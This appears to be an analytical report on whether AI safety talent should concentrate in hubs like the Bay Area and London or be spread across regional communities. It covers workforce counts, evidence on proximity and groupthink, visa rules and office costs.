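# Concentrating AI safety talent in hubs or building regional communities

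## What AI safety hubs are and where the field's people work

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through human misuse or because a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Technical researchers study how models work inside, test them for dangerous abilities and look for better ways to train and monitor them. Policy specialists work on laws, standards and international agreements. Roughly 1,100 people worked in the field full-time in 2025, a large share of them in the San Francisco Bay Area or London.

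People who do *field-building*, which means bringing newcomers into AI safety and supporting them, disagree about whether this arrangement is good. A funder with one grant can fund either more desks in Berkeley or the first paid organiser in a city that has none. A researcher who has just finished a doctorate in Toronto and an organisation opening a second office face similar choices. All of them need to know where the next person, desk or grant adds most. This is a narrower question than whether hubs are good, because a city that was the right place for the first four hundred people may be the wrong place for the next one.

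A *hub* is a city where many AI safety organisations and researchers work close together, usually with a shared office. A *regional community* is an organised group of AI safety people in a city or country outside the main hubs. It can range from a student society with a reading course to a group with paid staff and its own research programme, so there is no sharp distinction between a regional community and a hub.

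AI safety hubs mostly provide shared offices, fellowships and events. A shared office houses several organisations and independent researchers. Fellowships are funded programmes of some weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, and they bring in a new cohort each season. One event was *Dine & Align*, a dinner at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where 30 fellows from two programmes in Cambridge, England, came to meet people from the wider British field. In total, 61 people attended. A regional community can copy all of this on a smaller scale, but it is much harder to match a hub's nearby employers, above all the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). Having these employers nearby lets researchers change jobs without changing cities.

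The field could be organised geographically in broadly three ways. With one dominant hub, the Bay Area keeps growing and serious newcomers move there. With several hubs, the AI safety communities in London and perhaps one or two other cities grow large enough for a researcher to spend a whole career in any of them. With many regional communities, money and organisers go to places where the field now has a dozen people or none. These arrangements overlap in practice, since regional communities often train people who then leave for a hub.

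### How the Bay Area became the centre

The Bay Area was an AI safety hub before the frontier labs existed. *The SF Bay Area*, Ruby's short history on the AI Alignment Forum, dates the hub's beginning to February 2005, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, moved there. MIRI was one of the first organisations to treat advanced AI as a danger, and it said it moved to be in contact with donors and to find staff and collaborators. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, followed from New York in 2013. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and became the field's largest funder. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. By then, an AI safety organisation that settled elsewhere would be far from its funders, its likely recruits and the companies whose models it wanted to study.

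The careers organisation 80,000 Hours finished moving to the Bay Area in 2017, after getting visas for its whole team, but went back to Britain in 2019. Ruby also records complaints from about 2016 onwards that newcomers arrived hoping for a community but found a few well-connected people whose time everybody wanted.

The most serious attempt to reconsider the Bay Area came in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had emptied the offices. It began among the rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong and supplied many of the early AI safety researchers. People proposed college towns such as Austin, Ann Arbor and Oxford, and European cities including Berlin, Prague and Tallinn. MIRI was separately weighing the Toronto area against rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, summarises the debate and favours staying.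 The employee disliked living in the Bay Area, however, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if there had been no practical obstacles.

The argument rests on how hard it would be for others to follow MIRI if it moved. The author estimated that the Bay Area had 400 or more rationalists, and saw no way to move one organisation out of that network without damaging the rest. People needed jobs, partners, friends and, if they came from outside the United States, visas. They also needed to be able to change jobs. Someone who leaves an employer in the Bay Area can find another without losing their social circle, but in a small town with a single AI safety organisation, they would probably have to leave their friends as well as the job. When the author and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they came up with five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

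These numbers are rough. The 400 comes from counting group houses and assuming that about half the community lived in them, and it describes a social scene rather than a workforce. Rural New Hampshire was also close to the hardest place to attract people to, and Boston would surely have drawn more than five. But the reasoning does explain why so few people moved as a result of the discussion. Nobody gains much by leaving alone, the proposed destinations were scattered over two continents, and people wanted incompatible things from a new home, such as low rents or high salaries. MIRI was still publicly discussing its location in May 2021, but the wider community stayed where it was.

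This is a good argument against breaking up an existing hub, but it is much less useful for deciding where a newcomer should go. The same post urged the community to put more effort into secondary hubs such as Prague. It named Boston as the best fallback inside the United States and Oxford as the best outside it, partly because Oxford is an hour from London by train. One commenter doubted that the Berkeley hub had mattered as much as people assumed, and thought that New York, Boston and Seattle would have had communities wherever MIRI had settled.

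### London

London became the second hub quickly. The London Initiative for Safe AI, or LISA, opened its shared office in September 2023. Its founding team, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, gave five reasons for the choice of city:

- London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices.
- It had many researchers and engineers who wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to California, because of visas, partners, family or culture.
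- The British government had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up a safety institute, and policymakers and researchers were within half an hour of one another.
- Visitors from the United States and the rest of Europe could reach it easily.
- Fellowships already ran regular cohorts there, largely because British immigration rules were easier than American ones.

The founders were pitching to members and donors, so the list leaves out the drawbacks. But two of the five reasons concern people the Bay Area cannot get. By their account, London adds researchers to the field rather than competing with Berkeley for the same ones.

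LISA set out to help strong fellowship graduates, who often found no job because existing organisations had few openings. They then worked alone, which Fox and colleagues considered less productive. LISA offered them desks, meals, meeting rooms, help with immigration, and people nearby who could criticise a new idea in ten minutes. It charged long-term residents at rates that depended on their circumstances. Early residents included Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. The training programme ARENA and the London extension of MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley, also worked from the office. By early 2025, when LISA advertised for a new chief executive, the office was near Old Street and also housed the Pivotal, LASR Labs, PIBBSS and Catalyze programmes, as well as individual researchers with ties to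 more than 50 other organisations and universities.

LISA has since outgrown that office. It plans to move in 2027 to a new building in King's Cross, where it has agreed to take 82,000 square feet on six floors, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026). OpenAI expects to fit 544 people into its new London premises a short walk away, which measure 88,500 square feet according to its law firm, Osborne Clarke (2026). At the same density, LISA would have room for about 500. It will probably seat fewer because it also runs events, but even 300 would be a large number for a field of this size.

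The frontier labs are growing even faster. In April 2026, Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London, about 60 of them AI safety researchers, and was taking an office for around 800, according to Pip White, its head for northern Europe, quoted in TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion*. The National (2026) reports that the company ranks London among its main centres for both research and business outside the United States. OpenAI also had around 200 people in the city that month, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* adds that the company intends to make London its largest research hub outside the United States.

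Only some of this is safety work. If Anthropic kept its present proportions, a full office would hold about 240 safety researchers, but it isn't committed to doing so, and much of the hiring will be in sales and engineering. OpenAI's London research team had 30 people in February, and *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026) describes its focus as developing frontier models. A lab's presence in a city also doesn't guarantee a safety team. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a set of observations from a 2026 survey of the field, reports that xAI and DeepSeek have almost no safety team.

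The labs also compete for staff and space. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. The article also quotes a recruiter who warns that local start-ups are finding it harder to hire top people. Small safety organisations recruit many of the same engineers, so they probably have the same difficulty.

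### Boston and the labs' other offices

Boston, whose strength is academic, is the clearest example of a place between a regional community and a hub. Research groups at MIT and Northeastern University work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment, and Harvard and MIT both have active student groups. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local nonprofit, supports those students and runs research fellowships. Four of the area's groups had a total of about 32 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 5% of the technical field.

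Boston has lacked employers outside the universities, but this may be changing. Anthropic announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in September 2026. *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies* (Petersen, 2026) reports that some officials welcomed the news, while others in the area worried about job losses and hacking by AI agents. A month later the company opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company gave no headcount. An office of unknown size does not make a hub, but it gives local researchers a possible employer where there was none.

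### How concentrated the field is

The figure of 1,100 comes from a September 2025 tally of organisations, which found about 600 full-time workers in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. The compiler searched for organisations and estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety. This method misses academics who do safety research under another label, and one reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were absent. The figures also go out of date quickly. The tally listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic worldwide, and seven months later the company counted about 60 in London alone.

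The headquarters of the tally's largest employers give a rough idea of where the field's people work. In the Bay Area, Anthropic, OpenAI, the model-testing nonprofit METR and the interpretability company Goodfire had about 125 people combined. In London, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had about 115. Counting smaller groups would widen the Bay Area's lead, since Redwood Research, FAR AI, Constellation and MATS all work from Berkeley. Policy staff, who need to be near governments, are more spread out. The European AI Office in Brussels had 50, more than any other policy employer on the list.

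A better count may soon come from a survey of every AI safety organisation's headcount and spending, which MATS paid for in spring 2026. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by the contractor who did the survey, anticipated a formal report later that year. Any total will be approximate, according to the notes. The same few people held senior roles at several organisations, often because they had funded them, and contractors were not on any organisation's list. The survey also took place just before a large inflow of new money, so its totals will probably be too low by the time they are published.

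Job advertisements once showed a higher concentration. Of the 112 AI safety and policy roles in an old snapshot of the 80,000 Hours job board, undated but no earlier than 2022, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 were elsewhere or remote. The snapshot counted vacancies rather than people and predates London's recent growth, so it should not guide a decision now.

Academic publishing is much more widely spread. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific research, counts AI safety papers by the country of their authors' institutions. By its count, the United States produced 21% of papers from 2019 to 2024, China 12%, Germany 5%, and the United Kingdom and India 4% each. The three most productive institutions are Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.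 MIT is fourth with 452 papers, just ahead of Stanford and Berkeley, and no British institution is in the top ten. Among the most highly cited papers, the American share rises to 30% and the British share to 6%, but even these papers are far from concentrated in two hubs.

Most of the gap comes from what ETO counts. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses "a very broad definition" that includes security and related concerns, and it identifies articles with a machine-learning model that sometimes lets in irrelevant papers. The count also leaves out unpublished research, which removes much of what the labs do, and papers that appeared only in Chinese, which understates China's output. ETO's percentages imply some 56,000 papers over six years, or more than eight a year for each of the 1,100 people in the other tally, so most of the people who wrote them must be outside that tally. They are computer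 scientists working on robustness, privacy or security at ordinary universities, and many have probably never thought of themselves as part of an AI safety field. For someone hoping to start a regional community in Munich or Bangalore, they are the obvious people to approach first.

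## What working side by side adds, and the risk of groupthink

Computer scientists in Munich or Bangalore already publish, read one another's papers and hold video calls without an AI safety hub nearby. A hub is worth its rent only if being in the same place adds something beyond this. Economists call such a gain an *agglomeration effect*, meaning that people or firms become more productive because many others in their field are close.

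This could plausibly happen in AI safety. A researcher might learn over lunch that someone nearby tried the same experiment last month and it failed. A colleague might find the flaw in an idea before anyone has spent weeks on it. Two people who have shared an office for a few months would know whether they work together well enough to start an organisation. When either of them applies for a job, someone the employer trusts might have seen their work firsthand.

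In 2024, 36 MATS fellows continued their research for four months after the main programme. About 45% worked from LISA's office in London, 11% worked from an office in Berkeley and the rest were remote. MATS found that some fellows felt isolated or missed the collaborative energy of the main programme. One group was extending a former fellow's research without knowing it, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. One fellow co-founded a new organisation, Decode Research. This evidence is thin because it comes from fewer than 20 respondents and doesn't compare the output of London and remote fellows. MATS could also prevent missed introductions by keeping better track of projects, which doesn't require a shared office. Access to an office doesn't guarantee contact either, since 17% of the fellows who signed up for the London office used it little or not at all.

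### References and hiring

The evidence on references is better. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. An organisation with too few supervisors can't support a new hire who needs a lot of help, so it relies on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement it knows. These signals mattered most in hiring, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

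MATS has an interest in this finding because its fellowship supplies such endorsements, but employers outside the programme describe the same thing. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, Dovetail, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he finds it much easier to take on someone he knows than to vet a stranger from the internet.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. By MATS's count, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. In its written summary, MATS puts connections and résumé ahead of skills, which doesn't match these counts. Some people named several benefits, so the figures for connections and references can't be added to give the share who gained from contacts. MATS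 also believes that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

Both findings support a temporary stay in a hub more than living there. A newcomer can get the reference from a three-month fellowship. The employers interviewed also wanted mentors to write standardised evaluations, which an organisation in any city could read. However, the shortage of senior people is a real problem for regional communities, because a newcomer there may never work beside anyone whose endorsement a frontier lab would recognise.

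### Evidence from inventors and scientists

The large studies of proximity come from outside AI safety. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 American inventors to see whether they patented more when more inventors in their field worked in the same city. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, which means that doubling the size of a cluster was associated with about 5% more patents per inventor, and a tenfold increase with about 17% more.

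The correlation may not be causal. Promising inventors might choose big clusters, or a local subsidy might both attract inventors and raise their output. Moretti ran two tests to rule out these explanations. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title that the *American Economic Review* has accepted, found that neither test works. The first was meant to show what happens when an inventor moves, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that comes with moving. A corrected version showed no effect. The second used the growth of a field in other cities to isolate outside causes of a cluster's growth, but a coding error had left the data unsorted by city. Once Wiebe fixed the error, the result was no longer statistically significant.

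Wiebe doesn't conclude that the effect is zero, because the data may misclassify some moves and so hide a real effect. But in *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe also reports that larger clusters seem to produce lower-quality patents, judging by citations, whereas Moretti found higher quality. Coefficient Giving commissioned Wiebe's work because Moretti's paper was its main evidence on technology clusters when it made grants on housing policy. More recently, in *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) used a method based on state taxes and found that the arrival of top inventors causally affects how much local inventors patent, so the question is still open.

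Even at face value, Moretti's estimate is modest. A safety researcher who left a group of 30 for a hub of 300 would produce 17% more, assuming that safety research behaves like patenting. That is a big assumption, because the patents date from 1971 to 2007, when working at a distance was harder, and companies file some patents mainly for use in lawsuits. On the other hand, cluster size doesn't capture how much someone who studies a frontier lab's models gains from working near that lab.

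*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) looked at originality instead of volume. It compares teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million journal articles from 1960 to 2020. It measures breakthroughs by *disruption*. An article's score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the article, *b* is the number that cite both the article and its references, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. An article with a score above zero counts as disruptive because later researchers no longer needed the work before it.

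The share of disruptive articles fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between authors grew from zero to more than 600 km. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. With controls for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%. Remote teams' articles received more citations on average.

The difference in who helped conceive the research was larger. Lin and colleagues used authors' statements of who had done what to compare the same scientists in local and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in local teams and 51% in remote ones. Distance mattered most between senior and junior people. In remote teams, two authors with equal citations conceived the work together 33% of the time, but this fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In local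 teams, the figure stayed near 34% regardless of the citation gap.

This last result probably applies best to AI safety, which has many newcomers who need to learn from senior researchers which problems are worth working on. It may also matter more in future, because the employers MATS interviewed expect AI agents to take over much of the routine execution, leaving people to choose the problems. But the study excludes conference papers, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. It also defines "local" only as being in the same city, so the results can't show what a shared office adds.

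The disadvantage of working at a distance may also have disappeared. *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) studied more than ten million research teams from 1961 to 2020. According to a summary of the project, also titled *Disrupting science*, the study compared teams' work before and after members moved apart. On average, moving apart made the work less disruptive, but in the 2010s the effect faded and then turned positive. VoxEU's *Disrupting science* attributes this change to better technology for remote work.

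Frey worked on both studies, but their findings conflict, since Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period. The recent years are the better guide for AI safety because most of the field's growth came after 2010, and its researchers work in code and text that anyone can share. Researchers who already have collaborators and a settled project probably lose little by living outside a hub, while those still looking for both have more to gain from one.

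### The groupthink argument

Close contact may also make people think alike. *Groupthink* is the tendency of a close group to converge on shared views and stop testing them. Some critics inside the field say that a "Berkeley bubble" has formed. They say the people closest to the funding and the headquarters are young, educated, very online and politically similar, and seldom meet a conservative or a career civil servant as an equal. When MIRI was looking for a new location, people discussed walkability and ticks at length, but hardly anyone asked whom they would never meet there. The critics rely mostly on personal experience and one long discussion thread, and they worry mainly about losing political allies rather than about bad research.

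Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, has reported more directly on the research, describing a field in which the same donors fund the training programmes and the nonprofits, and researchers in the Bay Area live with, date and work beside people at the labs they are meant to scrutinise. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, which have no formal peer review. When David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked why they avoided academic venues, one reason they gave was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

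Two examples suggest that this affects research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that enthusiasm for *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer models, was misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Other researchers warned that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers on *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They compared this with the 1970s studies of ape language, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see.

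Some prominent insiders agree. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an earlier survey of 17 AI safety experts on the field's big mistakes, in which insularity was among the main complaints. A small field that takes a neglected danger seriously will look uniform from outside, so this complaint doesn't prove that the shared views are wrong. People in hubs also change their minds. Google DeepMind, for instance, has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

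Some organisers claim that London and the Bay Area already have different priorities, and that the disagreement improves both. DeepMind's retreat fits this claim, since its headquarters are in London. If they are right, this would be a strong argument for having several hubs. But one company's decision isn't enough to tell whether the difference is between cities or between employers. UK AISI is also in London, and people who test models for a government would have different priorities in any city.

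### Why fewer links can help

A more general reason to worry about close contact applies even to people who reason perfectly well. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers, A to D, who must choose between an old treatment that everyone understands and a new one that may be better or worse. Each tests whichever treatment they think is better, and only tests of the new one produce useful information. At the start, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively, so C and D test it and A and B don't.

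Suppose that the new treatment is better, but each test has a 40% chance of a bad result. If the treatment were worse, that chance would be 60%. Each bad result therefore leads a researcher to multiply the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. One bad result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and D keeps testing. A second lowers them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, and D gives up.

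In Zollman's example, all four researchers see every result. The same arithmetic shows what happens if they sit in a line, C–A–B–D, and see only their own results and their neighbours'. A researcher whose probability is above 0.5 tests the new treatment in the next round.

| Researcher | Start | Two bad results, all shared | Two bad results, in a line | Two good results, all shared | Two good results, in a line |
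|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

With full sharing, all four drop the better treatment after two bad results, and they don't discover the mistake because nobody tests it again. The chance of this in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In the line, D never hears about C's bad result, so D keeps testing the better treatment and may still correct the mistake. The last two columns show the line's disadvantage. After two good results, everyone in the fully connected group switches to the better treatment at once, while A in the line is still using the old one.

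Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each network. The sparser networks reached the right answer more often but took longer. Among groups of six, four of the five most reliable networks would have split if any one link had been removed.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions and found that the benefit of sparse networks usually vanished (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman's simulations had given the old option a success rate of 0.5 and the better one 0.501. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sparse networks was under two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared by 0.525. Larger groups also gained less from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected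 network was right 99.12% of the time and a ring, in which each researcher has two neighbours, was right 100% of the time. But the connected network took an average of 20 rounds and the ring took 1,977.

So fewer links help only when a group is small, its samples are small and the options are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety look like that, since perhaps a dozen people work on some questions and experiments on today's models are weak evidence about later ones. But the field is short of time, and a hundredfold delay would be far too long for a gain of less than one percentage point. It isn't clear which published model, if any, matches a real research community. Zollman (2025) himself writes in a review of this research that network structure and belief have no simple relationship.

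### Whether distance makes people independent

The links in these models represent the sharing of experimental results, which researchers can do online. A researcher who moves from Berkeley to Lisbon but still reads the Alignment Forum daily keeps most of those links, even without the lunches with Berkeley colleagues. If the Lisbon group teaches the same introductory course and applies to the same funder as groups in Berkeley, its members will probably come to the same views a little later.

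Zollman also tested a wheel, which is a ring with one member whose results everybody sees. It was less reliable than the ring but more reliable than a fully connected network. Regional communities that all follow one forum or one grantmaker resemble the wheel more than the ring. The comparison is loose, because a funder shares preferences rather than data. Still, it suggests that opening ten new groups with the same funder and reading list would add few independent views.

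Recruiting people with different backgrounds would add more independence than distance does. The academics who publish on robustness or security answer to other funders and reviewers, and many never absorbed the assumptions of the Berkeley founders. Both regional communities and hubs gain some independence by hiring them. Distance helps mainly because a group far from Berkeley has fewer insiders to choose from and has to look elsewhere.

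### What a hub can do about it

The complaints above suggest some warning signs:

- Outside specialists recognise a hub's new methods as old ones.
- The same few people write, fund and review the work on a question.
- A research direction grows because a lab leader or grantmaker likes it, with no new result to explain the growth.
- Nobody in the building will defend an approach that was popular two years ago.

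The last sign is the most worrying if Zollman's model is even roughly right, because a group that has stopped testing an idea can't discover that it was wrong to drop it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require people to talk less. Some researchers can stubbornly keep working on the less promising option, and the community can set a standard for how much evidence it needs before it accepts or rejects a theory. For a funder, the first remedy means paying one or two capable people to continue an unfashionable project. A hub can also ask researchers to write down their opinions of a proposal before they discuss it, which limits their influence on one another only briefly.

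Outside review is harder to arrange. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A hub could instead pay a sceptical academic to read a draft within a week.

LISA's founders counted on quick criticism from neighbours. By 2024 the office also held regular Thursday talks. MATS records that the speakers included external visitors and organisations such as Apollo Research. How much such talks protect against groupthink depends on who is invited to speak. A security researcher from a London university who doubts the whole premise might catch a mistake that the office had missed, but a visitor from Berkeley with the same funder would probably miss it too.

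## Visas, relocation and the cost of running a hub

A hub can help only people who can get there. For a foreign researcher with an American job offer, the usual route is the H-1B, a visa for work that requires a specialised degree. The employer has to petition for it, and most employers compete for 85,000 places a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with an advanced degree from an American university. Universities, government research bodies and certain nonprofit research organisations are exempt from this cap. Nonprofit status alone isn't enough for an exemption, so a safety nonprofit should find out early whether it qualifies.

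### Who can come

In September 2025, President Trump barred new H-1B workers from entering the United States unless their employer paid $100,000. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) set the rule to expire after a year unless he extended it. Later guidance limited the payment mainly to people outside the country who had no valid H-1B, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS Announce $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025). A foreign student already in the country could usually switch to an H-1B without the payment.

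Employers don't currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling in July. Trump extended the proclamation for another year in September 2026, but the government still can't collect the fee. In its guide *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025, updated September 2026), the law firm Brown Immigration Law expects the appeal to continue into 2027. The government could still win, since a judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025.

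In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap. USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that decides the petitions, confirms that cap-exempt employers would not pay. A Berkeley professor could therefore hire from abroad without paying this fee, but a company recruiting a foreign Stanford graduate would have to pay it, even though the 2025 fee usually did not apply to such graduates. In early December, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Issues Proposed Rule Imposing $103K Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) still listed the rule as proposed.

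The same page summarises a warning from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the fee could leave some of the 85,000 places unused. Frontier labs might benefit, because they could afford the fee and would no longer have to win places in a lottery, which already favours better-paid jobs. A small safety organisation without an exemption might have to stop hiring from abroad.

Neither fee applies to the O-1 or the J-1, the other two American visas that safety researchers commonly consider. Britain's main routes are the Global Talent and Skilled Worker visas.

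| Visa | Whom it suits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B (US) | Someone with a specialised job offer | The cap and lottery, unless the employer is exempt |
| O-1 (US) | A researcher with an outstanding record | Proving "extraordinary ability"; an employer or agent must petition |
| J-1 (US) | A visiting researcher or trainee | Finding an approved exchange sponsor; some holders must later spend two years in their home country |
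| Global Talent (UK) | A recognised or promising researcher | Getting an endorsement or having won an eligible prize |
| Skilled Worker (UK) | Someone with a job offer from a licensed employer | Meeting the salary threshold; changing employer requires a new application |

The Global Talent visa is the most useful of these for an independent researcher, because it doesn't require a job offer and lets the holder change employers freely. That suits people who have finished a fellowship and are still looking for a job. The British government often revises its fees and salary thresholds, so an employer comparing the two countries will need the current figures.

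Programmes have started to plan for visa failures. Most fellows in MATS's summer 2026 cohort were due to work in Berkeley from June to August. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, lists London as a fallback for anyone who can't get an American visa. Fellows who go to London can still take part, but only a few of the mentors are in Britain, so they may have to work with a mentor eight time zones away.

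Mox, a shared office in San Francisco, is trying to bring people in instead. In early 2026, it planned a Global Expert Fellowship to host independent researchers and other specialists on J-1 visas. Mox says that, unlike many organisations, it can meet the State Department's cultural exchange requirements. It considers the fellowship its most valuable project for the year, and in March it reached the fundraising target that it said would guarantee it. J-1 visas are temporary, so fellows who want to stay will eventually need a different visa. Established organisations also have trouble with visas, and Mox's list of private offices included London's BlueDot Impact, marked "pending visa".

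Since Brexit, most EU citizens have needed a visa to work in Britain, and an organiser in Zürich complained in 2025 that London, the nearest large hub to continental Europe, had become much harder to reach. LISA's founders were right that British rules were easier than American ones, but this matters little to a German, who can work in Prague or Lisbon without a visa. If an office were in an EU city, any EU citizen could start work there as soon as they were hired.

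Some people can't use any of these hubs. The American government has banned travel from 39 countries, and many researchers elsewhere lack the savings to move or a passport that lets them stay. Without a local group, these people would have to work alone or leave the field.

### Who is willing to move

Many people who could get a visa still won't move. Supporters of new hubs worry most about mid-career professionals. A 42-year-old engineer in Seattle may have a mortgage, children at school and a partner with a job, which make moving to Berkeley harder than it is for a recent graduate. Many AI safety employers require relocation or strongly prefer it, so the engineer may stay in Seattle and do something else, even if convinced that the work matters. People who could start an organisation may also do something else if they can't move to where the other founders are.

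This argument is stronger because the field is short of people who can supervise others, and people with fifteen years of experience are more likely to have managed a team. But nobody seems to have counted how many such experienced people turn down safety jobs because of location. Employers could easily find out by asking everyone who declines an offer or withdraws whether location was a reason.

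The best-known example of people moving in large numbers comes from the effective altruism movement, which supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff. In early 2022, many of its members went to live in the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had its headquarters. Most stays were temporary, and FTX collapsed that November. Some organisers took the episode as proof that people would move if the benefits were good enough, but a few months abroad is a much smaller commitment than moving a family.

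Supporters of new hubs accept that there are four arguments against them:

- Few people can set up a hub well, and those who can have other valuable work to do.
- An office needs people to fill it, but people have little reason to gather in a city without one.
- Offices are expensive, although the field as a whole isn't short of money.
- A new hub may keep people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington, where they would have achieved more.

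The last objection is the most serious, because a new office could harm the field even if it ran well. Moretti's contested estimate of a 17% gain gives a rough idea of the loss. By that estimate, if a regional office kept six people from moving to a hub, the field would lose about as much work as it would gain if the office retained one equally able person who couldn't move and would otherwise have left the field. The loss could be larger for people whose work depends on contact with a frontier lab, or close to zero if Wiebe's corrections are right. Still, in a city like Seattle, with thousands of settled engineers, only a few would need to change careers to make up for the loss.

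Visiting is a partial substitute for moving. Metaculus, a forecasting organisation, sends staff to San Francisco a couple of times a month, where they work from Mox. Mox gives 19 organisations free drop-in access for such visits. An employer could similarly hire an engineer who lives in Seattle and spends a few days in the Bay Area each month. This arrangement is harder from Asia or Australia, partly because working hours there barely overlap with those in London and California.

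### What a desk costs

Mox's published finances allow a rough estimate of its cost per person. From May 2025 to January 2026, it spent about $130,000 a month and earned about $100,000 a month from memberships, private offices and visiting fellowships. It had 183 members, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical day. It expects spending to settle at around $160,000 a month and hopes to have at least 300 members and 120 to 150 daily users.

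| Measure | Calculation | Dollars per month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per member | 130,000 ÷ 183 | 710 |
| Cost per daily user | 130,000 ÷ 80 to 130,000 ÷ 50 | 1,625–2,600 |
| Shortfall per member | 30,000 ÷ 183 | 164 |
| Cost per member if Mox meets its targets | 160,000 ÷ 300 | 533 |
| Cost per daily user if Mox meets its targets | 160,000 ÷ 150 to 160,000 ÷ 120 | 1,067–1,333 |

These figures overstate the cost of a desk because the same money paid for much else. In its first year, Mox housed 15 private offices, hosted 377 events and supported five residential programmes, including one with 30 fellows and another with 17. Most events were free or cheap to attend. Mox also gives its annualised spending as roughly $1.2 million, or $100,000 a month, which would reduce the cost per member to about $550. The shortfall is a better guide to what a donor's money buys, since members and tenants covered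 more than three-quarters of the monthly bill.

Salaries and the building each took 35–40% of Mox's spending. Salaries came to $109,000 to $125,000 a year per person for a team of five, and the 40,000-square-foot building cost $14 to $16 per square foot a year. Mox attributes its low costs partly to good deals on rent, which another hub can't count on finding. LISA's new building in King's Cross is unlikely to be as cheap.

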